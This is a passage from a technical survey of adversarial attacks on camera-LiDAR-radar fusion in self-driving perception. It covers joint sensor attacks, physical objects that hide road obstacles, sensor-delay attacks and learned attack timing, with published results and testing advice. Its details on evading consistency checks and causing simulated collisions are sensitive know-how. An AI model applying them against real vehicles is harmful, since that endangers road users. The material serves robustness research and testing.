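An attacker who can change several sensors' readings can reduce the clean evidence that would otherwise offset a corrupted sensor. They can also make the corrupted readings agree with each other, so that a check for disagreement doesn't detect them. Experiments usually find joint attacks stronger than single-sensor attacks, but most of these experiments also give the joint attacker a larger total budget.

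### Removing the evidence that would outvote an attack

The number of sensors an attacker must compromise depends on the fusion rule. Suppose again that the margins for "car" are 2 from the camera, 3 from the LiDAR and 1 from the radar, and that the attacker can lower the margin of any sensor they compromise to −10.

| Fusion rule | Sensors the attacker needs to hide the car |
|---|---|
| Plain average | Any one |
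| Average of margins clipped to ±2 | Any two |
| Majority vote | Any two |
| Report a car if any sensor detects one | All three |

With clipping, for example, an attack on both LiDAR and the camera lowers the fused margin to −1.

Under the last rule, an attack changes the output only if it targets all three sensors, and then it hides the car completely. A tester who adds sensors to the attack one at a time, and stops when adding the second has no effect, would wrongly report that the model is robust.

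### Keeping the sensors consistent

Some systems compare their sensors and raise an alarm if they disagree. With an alarm threshold of 2, Zhou and colleagues' proposed check, described earlier, lets the camera and radar distance estimates differ by up to twice their combined uncertainty. If the uncertainties are 5 m for the camera and 1 m for the radar, that limit is 12 m. An attacker who changes only the radar's estimate of a car 50 m ahead can move it to 62 m at most without raising the alarm. If the attacker moves both estimates to 80 m, they still agree, and only a third sensor or a comparison with earlier frames could expose the change.

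An attacker can keep sensors consistent more easily when hiding an object than when inventing one. If every detector misses a car, their outputs are all consistent with an empty road. But a fake car has to appear in each sensor's data at about the same place, with a plausible size and speed.

Attackers can sometimes keep the sensors' data consistent while tampering with only one sensor. The frustum attack on LiDAR, for example, was consistent with the clean camera image because the camera couldn't measure distance. Attackers need a joint attack when the clean sensor measures the quantity they want to falsify.

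### Perturbations that work against each other

Combining the best camera attack with the best LiDAR attack doesn't necessarily give the best joint attack. Suppose a model scores three classes by adding up evidence from both sensors. Within its limit, the camera attack can add 2.0 to "pedestrian" or 1.8 to "truck", and the LiDAR attack can add 2.0 to "truck" or 1.5 to "pedestrian". Combining the strongest attack on each sensor adds 2.0 to "pedestrian" and 2.0 to "truck", while aiming both attacks at "truck" adds 3.8 to that class.

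| Attack | Car | Truck | Pedestrian | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | 2 | Car |
| Best camera attack | 5 | 2 | 4 | Car |
| Best LiDAR attack | 5 | 4 | 2 | Car |
| Both of these together | 5 | 4 | 4 | Car |
| Both sensors aimed at "truck" | 5 | 5.8 | 2 | Truck |

Each separate attack raises the rival class that it can raise the most, but the two attacks raise different classes, so neither class overtakes "car". The coordinated attack uses a slightly weaker camera perturbation and succeeds. Separate attacks can also work against each other on position, if the camera perturbation pushes a box left and the LiDAR perturbation pushes it right.

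*Band Together* studied attacks on recommender systems that try to show a product to more users. To reduce the mismatch, mentioned earlier, between image and text gradients, it added a term to the attack that rewards agreement between them. This helped only slightly. In a PGD attack on one undefended model, the term raised the share of users with the product in their top 50 recommendations from 4.11% to 4.14%. The share was 0.67% before any attack. Across two models and three datasets, the term produced a relative increase in this share of between 0.4% and 1.6%.

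The first-order theory would predict such a small gain. Both versions of the attack took their gradients from one shared loss, so each perturbation was already the best small step towards the same goal. This isn't guaranteed when a tester optimises each sensor's perturbation separately, against a different loss or with the other sensor clean. Running PGD on all the inputs together, with one loss and a new gradient after every step, mostly avoids this problem.

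### Joint and single attacks on digital inputs

Ma's test uses gold price data instead of readings from physical sensors. The model receives two images of the same 15 trading days, one a chart of prices and trading volume and the other a grid of 15 technical indicators. Both images come from the same data, so misaligned or missing readings can't distort the comparison. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for chance and −1 if every prediction is wrong. The table shows results for PGD attacks with each pixel changed by at most 1/255.

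| Model | Clean | Chart attacked | Indicators attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, early fusion | 0.089 | −0.104 | −0.094 | −0.317 |
| Small network, separate encoders | 0.121 | −0.029 | 0.084 | −0.072 |
| ResNet-18, separate encoders | 0.095 | −0.774 | −1.000 | −1.000 |

Ma calls the models with separate encoders "late fusion", but they combine features before the final prediction, so they are middle-fusion models by this report's definitions.

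In the small networks, the joint attack lowers the score by about the sum of the drops from the two single attacks. With early fusion, the single attacks lower it by 0.193 and 0.183, and the joint attack lowers it by 0.406. With separate encoders, the single attacks lower it by 0.150 and 0.037, and the joint attack lowers it by 0.193. On ResNet-18, the joint attack can't do any more damage than changing the indicators alone, which already makes every prediction wrong.

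The joint attack changes twice as many pixels as a single-sensor attack by the same amount, so the total change was not matched. Ma also reports scores at a limit of 0.25/255. For the small networks, linear interpolation between the scores at the two limits gives a rough estimate of how the attacks would compare with equal total change.

| Model | Stronger single attack, 1/255 | Joint attack, same total change | Joint attack, same ℓ2 norm |
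|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.20 |
| Separate encoders | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

With the same total change, the joint attack is about as strong as the better single-image attack on the early-fusion model and weaker on the other model. With the same ℓ2 norm, the joint attack is clearly stronger only on the early-fusion model, which is about equally sensitive to the two images. This fits the first-order theory of shared budgets. The estimates are rough because clean scores vary by about 0.03 to 0.04 between training runs, the test set has only 279 days, and even the clean predictions are only slightly better than chance.

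In *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, Tian and Xu (2021) ran a similar comparison on models that recognise events from six seconds of sound and one video frame. They used two datasets, one covering 11 musical instruments and the other, Kinetics-Sounds, covering 27 human activities. The table shows accuracy.

| Dataset and attack | Clean | Sound attacked | Video attacked | Both attacked |
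|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments, FGSM | 88.5% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 15.4% |
| Instruments, PGD | 88.5% | 13.5% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Activities, FGSM | 72.4% | 33.4% | 15.1% | 8.2% |
| Activities, PGD | 72.4% | 6.2% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

This comparison did not match effort either, because the joint attacker could use the full limit on both inputs. With PGD, this hardly matters, because attacking the video alone leaves only 2 of the 104 instrument videos correctly classified, so a joint attack can't add much at this strength. Testing at weaker limits would better show how much attacking the second input adds.

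The size of the joint FGSM attack's advantage is uncertain. With only the video attacked, the same type of model scores 25.0% in the first result but 45.2% in a separate comparison of fusion methods on the instrument videos. With both inputs attacked, it scores 15.4% in each. Attacking the sound as well therefore lowers accuracy by about 10 or 30 points, depending on which video-only result is right.

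That comparison also gives a good reason to run joint attacks, which can reveal differences between fusion methods that video-only attacks miss. Five fusion methods had accuracies between 39% and 45% when only the video was attacked. When both inputs were attacked, the two methods that concatenate features classified 14 and 16 of the 104 videos correctly, while the three that add or mix features classified only 4 or 5 correctly. Tian and Xu suggest that more interaction between the inputs during fusion may make a model more vulnerable to joint attacks.

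Fusion didn't reliably help when both inputs were attacked. On the instrument videos, the fusion model scored 15.4% and a video-only model facing the same video attack scored 11.5%. The fusion model did worse than the video-only model on the other two datasets, scoring 8.1% against 18.7% on Kinetics-Sounds and 8.7% against 17.7% on the third.

### One object that changes several sensors

In digital attacks, the attacker can choose each sensor's perturbation separately. A physical object links them, because changing its shape alters both the camera image and the LiDAR points. If $\theta$ is a small change in shape and $J_i$ describes how sensor $i$'s reading responds to it, the gain in loss is approximately

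$$\Delta L \;\approx\; \Big(\sum_i g_i\Big)\cdot\theta, \qquad g_i = J_i^{\top}\nabla_{x_i}L .$$

The attacker adds the sensors' gradients together before choosing the shape, so the gradients can partly cancel. Suppose the shape has two adjustable features and the change in shape may have length 1. If the camera's gradient is (3, 0) and the LiDAR's is (−1, 2), their sum is (2, 2), because the LiDAR's −1 cancels part of the camera's 3.

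| Choice of shape | Gain through camera | Gain through LiDAR | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the camera | 3.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| Best for both together | 2.12 | 0.71 | 2.83 |
| Separate perturbation for each sensor | 3.00 | 2.24 | 5.24 |

The last row describes a digital attacker with a separate limit for each sensor. An attacker using a physical object can't perturb the sensors this independently, because the same shape has to fool both. Colour gives some extra freedom, since it changes the image without moving the LiDAR points. A shared budget also describes a physical attack poorly, because the natural limit applies to the object, and the attacker can't shift perturbation from the camera to the LiDAR.

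### A road object hidden from camera and LiDAR

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) were the first to test a simultaneous attack on camera and LiDAR in driving systems that combine them. They questioned the common assumption that an attacker can't corrupt every sensor at the same time. They attacked perception models from two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, which run separate camera and LiDAR detectors and merge the results using fixed rules.

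The attacker has full knowledge of both detectors and changes the shape of an object in the road so that neither detects it. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if both detectors missed the object, which would defeat any rule for merging their results. They digitally inserted each of three objects (a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car) into 100 KITTI scenes, 7 m ahead of the vehicle. Across four pairs of detectors, the attack succeeded in every scene for the cone and the bench, and in 91% to 97% of scenes for the toy car.

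The shapes changed by at most 2 cm in any direction. Random changes of about the same average size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so the result depends on optimisation, not just on an unusual shape. Tighter limits of 1 cm and 0.5 cm reduced the success rate to 93% and 76%. Optimising over varied positions gave an average success rate above 95% at distances of 5 to 35 m.

The tests with real sensors were more limited:

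| Test | Sensors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size cube on a road | LiDAR on a real vehicle | Detected in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for a normal cube |
| Miniature cone on a miniature road | Real camera and LiDAR | Hidden from both at 18 of 20 positions, compared with 1 of 20 for a normal cone |
| Full-size cone in a driving simulator | Simulated camera and LiDAR | Collision in 100 of 100 runs, compared with 0 of 100 for a normal cone |

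None of these tests involved driving a real vehicle with both sensors towards a full-size object. The cube test also covered only the older of the two LiDAR models used in the main experiments. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only rule-based fusion and left learned fusion networks for future work.

The strict success criterion doesn't prove that every success required deceiving both sensors. In each chosen scene, at least one of the two detectors found the normal object. If the camera would have missed a normal cone in some scene, the attack there only had to deceive LiDAR.

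### An object on a vehicle's roof

*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies a detector that learns to combine camera and LiDAR features. The attacker places an object on a vehicle's roof to make the detector miss that vehicle or detect vehicles that aren't there. The researchers optimised one shape and colouring for all the vehicles in a dataset, so the attacker doesn't need to know the scene in advance. They inserted the object digitally into both sensors' data for 12,284 vehicles in KITTI and 77,818 in their own dataset, XENITH.

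They also optimised versions aimed at only one sensor's branch of the network. The table shows how often each version hid the vehicle or created a false object.

| Object | KITTI | XENITH |
|---|---|---|
| Random shape and colour | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| Optimised through the LiDAR branch | 10.1% | 15.3% |
| Optimised through the camera branch | 28.4% | 49.6% |
| Optimised through both branches | 34.7% | 49.8% |

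Optimising through the LiDAR branch as well as the camera branch adds only 0.2 points on XENITH but 6.3 points on KITTI. The KITTI gain is larger than the 2.5 points by which the LiDAR version beats a random object. Tu and colleagues conclude that the attacks succeed mainly by corrupting image features.

Adding a camera made the detector more resistant to LiDAR-targeted attacks, but not to an attack optimised through both branches. An earlier attack on a LiDAR-only detector succeeded 33.2% of the time on KITTI and 32.6% on XENITH. Against the fusion model, LiDAR-targeted attacks succeeded only 10.1% and 15.3% of the time, while the attack optimised through both branches succeeded 34.7% and 49.8% of the time. The fusion model was therefore clearly more vulnerable to the strongest attack on XENITH, but the difference on KITTI was only 1.5 points.

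The camera also caused errors far from the object. The detector projects image features into 3D, and a pixel showing the object can line up with LiDAR points much farther away. The object could therefore cause false detections in distant places where it had added no LiDAR points.

All of these results come from simulated object insertion that left out shadows, transparency and reflective materials, and the experiments covered one type of fusion detector. Still, the results suggest that an attack that alters two sensors' data can do nearly all its damage through one of them.

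### Restoring one sensor at a time

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the two sensors. For the camera version, Tu and colleagues blocked the gradient from the LiDAR branch while designing the object, but they still inserted the finished object into both sensors' data. The results show which branch was useful for designing the attack, but not which sensor's altered data caused the detector to fail, because an object designed for the camera also changes the LiDAR points.

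A tester can separate the two by keeping the finished object fixed and restoring each sensor's clean data in turn. The possible results for a scene where the joint attack succeeds are:

| With clean camera data | With clean LiDAR data | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Detector recovers | Attack still works | The camera change is enough |
| Attack still works | Detector recovers | The LiDAR change is enough |
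| Detector recovers | Detector recovers | The attack needs both changes |
| Attack still works | Attack still works | Either change is enough |

The tester should count these cases scene by scene, because totals can hide the difference. Suppose a joint attack succeeds in 100 scenes, and it still works in 80 of them with clean LiDAR data and in 15 with clean camera data. Either of these breakdowns would give those totals:

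| Case | Breakdown A | Breakdown B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the camera change is enough | 80 | 70 |
| Only the LiDAR change is enough | 15 | 5 |
| The attack needs both changes | 5 | 15 |
| Either change is enough | 0 | 10 |

The attack needs both sensors three times as often in the second breakdown.

If the tester restores a clean LiDAR scan with no object on the roof, the camera image still contains one, and this mismatch could itself change the output. Restoring a scan that includes a harmless object of similar size avoids most of the mismatch. As a control, the tester can combine a camera image of the harmless object with a LiDAR scan of the empty roof. If that alone hides the vehicle, the detector is reacting to the mismatch and not to the adversarial design.

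With three sensors, the tester should restore each one alone and each pair, which takes six runs. The tester can learn from this how a particular attack works, but not whether a joint attack was necessary. Even if one object has to fool both sensors, a better camera-only attack might exist, so the tester also has to optimise single-sensor attacks under the same limits.

### Hiding a vehicle from three sensors

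Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, extended physical attacks to systems with a camera, LiDAR and radar. They placed two small objects near a target vehicle to hide it from all three sensors, then drove a test vehicle with real sensors towards the target in two locations. The system reported the target if any of its three detectors found it. The table shows the share of frames in which each detector found the target.

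| | LiDAR | Camera | Radar | Any detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without attack | 97% | 99% | 100% | Not reported |
| With attack | 4% | 7% | 0% | 10% |

The attack succeeded in 90% of 351 frames, close to the 89% (0.96 × 0.93) expected if the LiDAR and camera detectors failed independently. When a single detection is enough to reveal the target, an attack must fool both detectors at once, which is less reliable than fooling either one.

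The target stayed hidden at every distance above 15 m, but the system detected it in 24% of frames between 5 and 10 m. When Zhu and colleagues fed the recorded detections into Baidu Apollo's planning software, the planned drive ended in a collision at both locations. The test vehicle wasn't driving autonomously during the attacks.

A comparison on 100 KITTI scenes shows how much one clean sensor can matter. The radar data were simulated, because KITTI has none.

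| Attack | LiDAR detects | Camera detects | Radar detects | Any detector | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier roof object, designed for camera and LiDAR | 51% | 1% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Three-sensor attack, random positions | 93% | 45% | 88% | 99% | 1% |
| Three-sensor attack, optimised positions | 2% | 3% | 1% | 6% | 94% |

The roof object almost completely defeated the camera but had no effect on radar, so the system always detected the vehicle. LiDAR also still worked about half the time, so the attack would have failed in at least half the scenes even without radar. The poor result with random positions shows that having extra objects near the vehicle doesn't explain the attack's success.

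The researchers then attacked six systems that combine sensors inside a network or let one sensor direct the others. In all six, the share of targets detected fell from 100% to 10% or less. These systems included learned fusion, which the 2021 tests on Apollo and Autoware.AI had not covered.

Zhu and colleagues estimated how strongly each sensor influences a system by varying one property of the objects at a time, choosing properties that each affect mainly one sensor. They recorded the largest change in the final confidence score and converted the results into shares of influence.

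| System | LiDAR | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| WBFusion (merges separate detections) | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| BEVFusion | 0.81 | 0.19 | No radar |
| RadarNet | 0.90 | No camera | 0.10 |
| CRFNet | No LiDAR | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| LFusion | No LiDAR | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| RRPN | No LiDAR | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| HD-FPNet | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

Of the seven systems, only the one that merges separate detections depends about equally on all its sensors, which is why the researchers consider it the most robust. RRPN is an extreme example of a pipeline in which one sensor determines where the system looks, because it searches for objects only in regions proposed from radar data. Attacking its camera as well as its radar probably adds almost nothing.

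A sensor with a small share can still be vulnerable. BEVFusion's camera has a share of only 0.19, but the camera patches in *Fusion is Not Enough* worked against BEVFusion too. The shares also measure only relative influence, so a fragile system and a robust one can have the same shares. As in the roof experiment, each change may have affected more than one sensor, and restoring clean data would give a more reliable answer.

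### Access and coordination

Joint attacks usually require more from the attacker than single-sensor attacks, but how much more depends on whether the attacker uses a separate method for each sensor or one object against all of them.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | What the attacker must reach | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera patch | The full model and recordings of the place or target | A surface in the camera's view | Little, once in place |
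| False LiDAR points | The approximate position of a real vehicle | The LiDAR, using active equipment | Continuous during the attack |
| Separate attacks on several sensors | Whatever each attack requires | Every sensor, by a different method | All must work in the same frames |
| One type of object for several sensors | The full model, including every sensor's part | A place where all the sensors detect it | Little, once in place |

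Timing is the main obstacle to combining separate attacks. If three attacks each work independently in half of all frames, all three work together in only one frame in eight. Cao and colleagues also point out that using separate methods adds to the cost and is easier to notice. Zhu and colleagues describe radar as especially difficult to attack, because active attacks need extremely precise timing or a fixed position relative to the radar. In earlier experiments, researchers connected their equipment to the radar by cable or kept everything stationary.

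An attacker who uses a single object avoids most of this coordination because all the sensors observe it at the same time, but needs more knowledge and preparation. All three physical studies assume that the attacker has full access to the model while designing the object, whereas the frustum attack on LiDAR needed no knowledge of the model.

Some attacks can still work when the attacker knows less about the target model. The toy cars that Cao and colleagues designed for one pair of detectors also worked on other pairs about 75% of the time. The roof objects transferred less well, but still did better than random objects. On the KITTI model, an object designed on XENITH succeeded 18.2% of the time, compared with 34.7% for one designed on KITTI and 7.6% for random objects. On the XENITH model, an object designed on KITTI succeeded 16.9% of the time, compared with 49.8% for one designed on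 XENITH and 9.2% for random objects.

In the digital experiments, the attacker avoids these difficulties by writing directly to every input. These experiments are useful for finding the worst case, but they provide little evidence of how often someone on a real road could corrupt two sensors at once.

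## Choosing which sensor to disturb over time

An attacker who can interfere with a moving vehicle only a limited number of times has to decide at every moment whether to act and on which sensor. The budget then counts interventions instead of limiting their size. If $b_{t,i}$ is 1 when the attacker disturbs sensor $i$ at time step $t$ and 0 otherwise, the condition is

$$\sum_t \sum_i b_{t,i} \le K .$$

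Attackers cannot try every schedule. With two sensors, 50 time steps and at most one disturbed sensor per step, there are $3^{50}$ (about $7\times10^{23}$) schedules before excluding those that exceed the budget. Attackers therefore use a rule of thumb or train a program to choose a schedule.

### What good timing is worth

Most work on intervention budgets concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The trained program, called a policy, turns each observation into an action. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attacked policies that play Atari games. They perturbed the observations only when the policy scored its best action far above its worst. In the tennis-like game Pong, this happens when the ball is close to the paddle. A perturbation then makes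 the policy miss the ball, but it has no effect on the score when the ball is far away. Across five games, this attack reduced the reward as much as attacking every step, while perturbing only a quarter of the steps.

In *Less is More*, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) also trained the attacker. In their simulation, a car turns left across traffic, and each test lasts at most 30 steps. An attacker that used PGD at every step caused collisions in 79% to 99% of tests, depending on the driving policy, and needed 17 to 23 interventions on average. An attacker that learned when to act caused collisions in 89% to 98% of tests and needed 2 to 3.5 interventions on average. Both attackers chose the false action they wanted from the car in the same way, so the comparison isolates the effect of timing fairly well. Neither attacker chose between sensors, because the driving policy receives a single list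 of speeds and positions.

### Why a genuine reading can mislead

A delay attack replaces a sensor's current reading with an older one. The perturbation is $\delta = x_{t-k} - x_t$, where $k$ is the delay in time steps, so the attacker can't use a gradient to choose its direction. The attacker can choose only the sensor, the moment and perhaps $k$.

Cameras and LiDARs record at different rates, so the vehicle's software has to pair their readings before fusion. It usually accepts a pair if their timestamps differ by less than a tolerance, such as 0.1 s. Suppose the LiDAR made a scan at 10.0 s and an attacker changes its timestamp to 10.3 s. The software then pairs the scan with the camera image from 10.3 s because their timestamps match. If a car is approaching at a relative speed of 20 m/s, the scan puts it 6 m farther away than it was when the camera recorded it.

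A check on either reading alone finds nothing wrong, because the delayed scan is real, with ordinary noise and plausible objects. The error appears only when the two readings are combined, and the delay has no effect if the vehicle and everything around it are standing still.

Faults can cause such delays without an attacker. *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness* (2025) shows that a camera image only 0.2 s old can be clearly displaced from the LiDAR points, and predicts that early and middle fusion will be affected most.

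### One late frame in detection and tracking

Shahriar and colleagues tested their delay attack, DejaVu, on two camera-LiDAR detectors. The table shows mAP for cars after a one-frame delay.

| Detector | Clean | Camera late | LiDAR late | Both late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, on KITTI | 84.1 | Almost unchanged | 9.7 | About as with LiDAR alone |
| BEVFusion, on nuScenes | 88.8 | 82.2 | 30.5 | 9.6 |

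Delaying LiDAR by one frame cut MVXNet's score by 88.5%. Strict scoring probably explains part of the drop. Under KITTI's usual rule of 70% overlap, the box for a 4 m long car fails if it lags by 0.8 m, the distance a car with a relative speed of 8 m/s moves in one frame at 10 frames a second. The detector may therefore have found many of the cars but placed them where they were a tenth of a second earlier. In an example with a five-frame delay, some boxes did shift towards the objects' past positions, while other objects went undetected.

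BEVFusion lost 6.6 points under the camera delay alone, 58.3 under the LiDAR delay alone, and 79.2 under both, which is more than the sum of the separate losses. The clean camera therefore limited the damage from the LiDAR delay. Delaying both sensors by one frame keeps them consistent with each other, but it did the most harm because neither sensor's data then matched the current scene.

The sensors ranked differently for tracking. A tracker has to recognise the same car from frame to frame, and its usual score, MOTA, falls when it misses objects, reports false ones or swaps identities. The tracker MMF-JDT depended more on the camera than on LiDAR, and delaying the camera by three frames lowered its MOTA by 73%. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that appearance matters more than exact position for matching cars between frames. The most sensitive sensor therefore depends on the task, although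 the three models also differ in design, which may explain part of the difference.

When both sensors were late by the same five frames, MOTA fell by only 1.4%. When the delays varied at random, it fell by 60.5%. *Alignment Sets for Sensor Fusion Against Temporal Misalignment* (Kuhse, Günzel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between relative and anchored alignment. Under relative alignment, only the time gaps between readings matter, so an equal delay to every sensor counts as no error. Under anchored alignment, each reading must also belong to a particular moment. The 1.4% drop suggests that the tracking test barely penalized uniform delay. Such a delay still matters on the road, because a vehicle moving at 20 m/s travels 10 m in half a second.

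In a simulator, Shahriar and colleagues also fed delayed LiDAR scans to Autoware, an open-source driving system. In one case the vehicle failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on, and in another it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. They did not test a physical vehicle, and their attacker needs access to the car's internal network.

### How the fusion design changes the weaker sensor

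In *Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks*, Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues (2025) delayed one sensor at a time in four camera-LiDAR detectors that perform the same task but differ in design. They used four KITTI driving scenes and required 50% overlap. The table gives recall averaged over the scenes at a delay of 0.2 s, the shortest they tested.

| Detector | Fusion, as they label it | Clean | Camera late | LiDAR late |
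|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOCs | Late | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Frustum ConvNet | Multi-stage | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| EPNet | Deep (middle) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| VirConv-L | Early | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

They conclude that LiDAR is the more vulnerable sensor, as *Sync or Sink?* (Kuhse, Holscher and colleagues, 2024) had also found. But in this table only EPNet shows a large difference between the sensors. The late-fusion and multi-stage detectors fail almost completely whichever sensor is late. Both types of detector depend on the sensors giving matching positions for an object, so an attacker with one intervention could use it on either sensor.

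The early-fusion detector, VirConv-L, hardly suffered, although early and middle fusion were expected to suffer most. Finkenzeller and colleagues attribute this to its access to the raw data from both sensors, but they tested only one detector of each kind, so that explanation needs more evidence. VirConv-L also kept a recall of 0.92 in the residential scene with LiDAR data 1.6 s old. At 30 km/h the test vehicle covers 13 m in that time, so the detector must have obtained current distances either from its camera side or from LiDAR data that reached it without the delay. A tester who sees such a result should check every path by which a sensor's data enter the model.

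A longer delay can harm detection less than a shorter one. On the highway, EPNet's recall fell to 0.55 when the camera was 0.4 s late but was back up to 0.79 at 1.6 s. Finkenzeller and colleagues found that a second car can arrive where the first one used to be, and a detector without memory then combines the two cars into one box that looks correct. Testing only the longest delay would therefore underestimate the attack.

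### An attacker that learns when and which

All these delay tests fix the sensor and the schedule in advance or draw the delays at random. Xiong and Chang (2026) instead trained an attacker, the Split Temporal Adversary (STA), to choose both when to attack and which input to disturb. STA attacks driving policies in the CARLA simulator. Each policy receives a front camera image and a short vector with the vehicle's state and planned waypoints, and controls the steering and throttle.

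At every step, the attacker receives the same observation as the policy, the action the policy would take without an attack, and the number of interventions left. Its trigger output decides whether to attack, and its selector output picks the camera or the vector. If the trigger fires, the policy receives the selected input from 10 steps earlier in place of the current one. The attacker may do this up to 30 times in an episode of at most 50 steps and is rewarded only for collisions. During training, the selector learns only from steps with an attack, since its choice has no effect on the others.

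Xiong and Chang also derive a rule for which input matters more. If $z^{(m)}$ stands for the features of input $m$, a delay of $k$ steps changes the policy's action by at most about

$$\|J_m\| \cdot \big\|z^{(m)}_{t-k} - z^{(m)}_t\big\| ,$$

where $J_m$ holds the rates at which the action changes with those features. This is gradient-based sensitivity, as in the weighted attacks described earlier, multiplied by how much the input has changed since the older reading. Suppose the sensitivities are 0.2 for the camera and 0.8 for the vector:

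| Moment | Change, camera | Change, vector | Product, camera | Product, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting in a queue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bend at steady speed | 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Hard braking | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The attacker should save the budget in the queue, delay the camera in the bend, and delay the vector during braking. Always delaying the same input would be wrong either in the bend or during braking.

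The rule is only a guide, because the product is an upper limit and the real effect is smaller if the features change in a direction to which the policy doesn't respond. The approximation also assumes small changes, but the changes over 10 steps of driving may not be small. Nor can the rule identify when a collision is possible, since a large change in steering is harmless on an empty road. STA never calculates the product, because the attacker has no access to the policy's gradients. Xiong and Chang suggest that the vector is often the more sensitive input, since values such as speed directly affect control, but they don't report how often the selector chose it.

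### Results that depend on the driving policy

The table shows the share of episodes that ended in a collision, over five runs of 50 episodes each. PPO and SAC are standard reinforcement learning algorithms. DARRL is a method designed to withstand perturbed observations, but Xiong and Chang trained all three policies on clean ones.

| Attack | PPO | SAC | DARRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
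| Random moments, one random input late | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| Random moments, both inputs late | 12.0% | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| PGD perturbations at learned moments | 16.8% | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| STA | 35.6% | 18.2% | 18.6% |

On the PPO policy, STA caused more than twice as many collisions as the strongest alternative. On DARRL, it was weaker than PGD (18.6% against 32.2%). The difference on SAC is too small to be meaningful with about 250 episodes per result. A policy that resists one kind of attack can be vulnerable to the other, so a tester needs to use both.

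STA also used fewer interventions on PPO, 24.2 per episode compared with 29.4 for PGD. Xiong and Chang present this as better use of the budget, but a collision ends the episode, so an attack that causes more collisions has fewer steps to act in. The budget is also large enough to attack 60% of the steps in a full episode. The left-turn attackers needed about three interventions, so a budget of five would be a harder test of timing.

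The random delays raise a question about why STA works. On PPO, delaying one input led to 10 collisions in 250 episodes and delaying both led to 30, compared with 17 without any attack. Delaying both inputs by the same 10 steps keeps them consistent with each other, so lateness may matter more on this policy than inconsistency between inputs, to which Xiong and Chang attribute the danger. The comparison is uneven, though, because delaying both inputs counts as one intervention but changes twice as many inputs.

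Xiong and Chang also attacked a driving policy based on a vision-language model, which takes images and a written instruction. The instruction never changes during an episode, so the attacker could delay only the images. STA caused collisions in 62% of episodes, while random delays and PGD caused them in 0% to 2%. Since the attacker had no choice of sensor, timing is the likelier source of STA's strength in other tests too. However, the test covered only one policy, and the reported variance across the five runs is zero, so the runs may have been nearly identical.

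### Separating timing from sensor choice

STA does not show whether an attacker gains by switching between a camera, a LiDAR and a radar, because its second input is a vector of vehicle state and waypoints, not a perception sensor. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) describes a similar learned choice, but among cooperating agents instead of sensors. In the delay tests, the weaker sensor differs between tasks and designs, which is a reason to expect some gain from switching, but the tests don't show that the weaker sensor changes from moment to moment within one drive.

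Xiong and Chang report no ablation, a test that removes one part of a method to measure what it contributes. Four kinds of attacker, each allowed the same number of delayed inputs, would separate the two choices:

| Moment | Sensor |
|---|---|
| Random | Random |
| Learned | Random |
| Learned | Always the same one, with a separate attacker trained for each sensor |
| Learned | Learned |

The value of timing is the gain from learning when to attack while still choosing the sensor at random. The value of switching sensors is the fully learned attacker's lead over the best attacker that always uses the same sensor. For instance, if a camera-only attacker with learned timing caused collisions in 33% of episodes on the PPO policy, switching would account for less than 3 of STA's 35.6 percentage points. If STA is compared only with random delays, gains attributed to the selector may come entirely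 from the trigger.

Until someone runs this comparison on perception sensors, testers have good reason to train an attacker to choose when to act, but less reason to train it to choose which sensor to disturb. It makes sense to first train one attacker per sensor for each task the vehicle performs, then add a selector. As with joint attacks, if a fully learned attacker does clearly worse than the best fixed one, that suggests the search failed.

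## Training and fusion methods that defend against either kind of attack

The right defence for a fusion model depends on which sensors an attacker can reach. A defender may know which sensor is at risk, know only that an attacker can corrupt one of them, or have to expect attacks on several at once. Khan and colleagues note that researchers have developed defences one sensor at a time, and the survey by Li and colleagues lists only four defences for cross-modal perception. A defence can also shift the weakness from one sensor to another, so it needs testing against an attacker who knows about it and can redistribute the perturbation budget among the sensors.

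### One known sensor

If only one sensor is exposed, the obvious defence is adversarial training on that sensor. Wang and colleagues write it as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f_\theta(\dots,\, x_i+\delta_i\odot m_i,\, \dots),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem described earlier, and the outer part adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the attacked inputs. Training recomputes the perturbations as the model changes.

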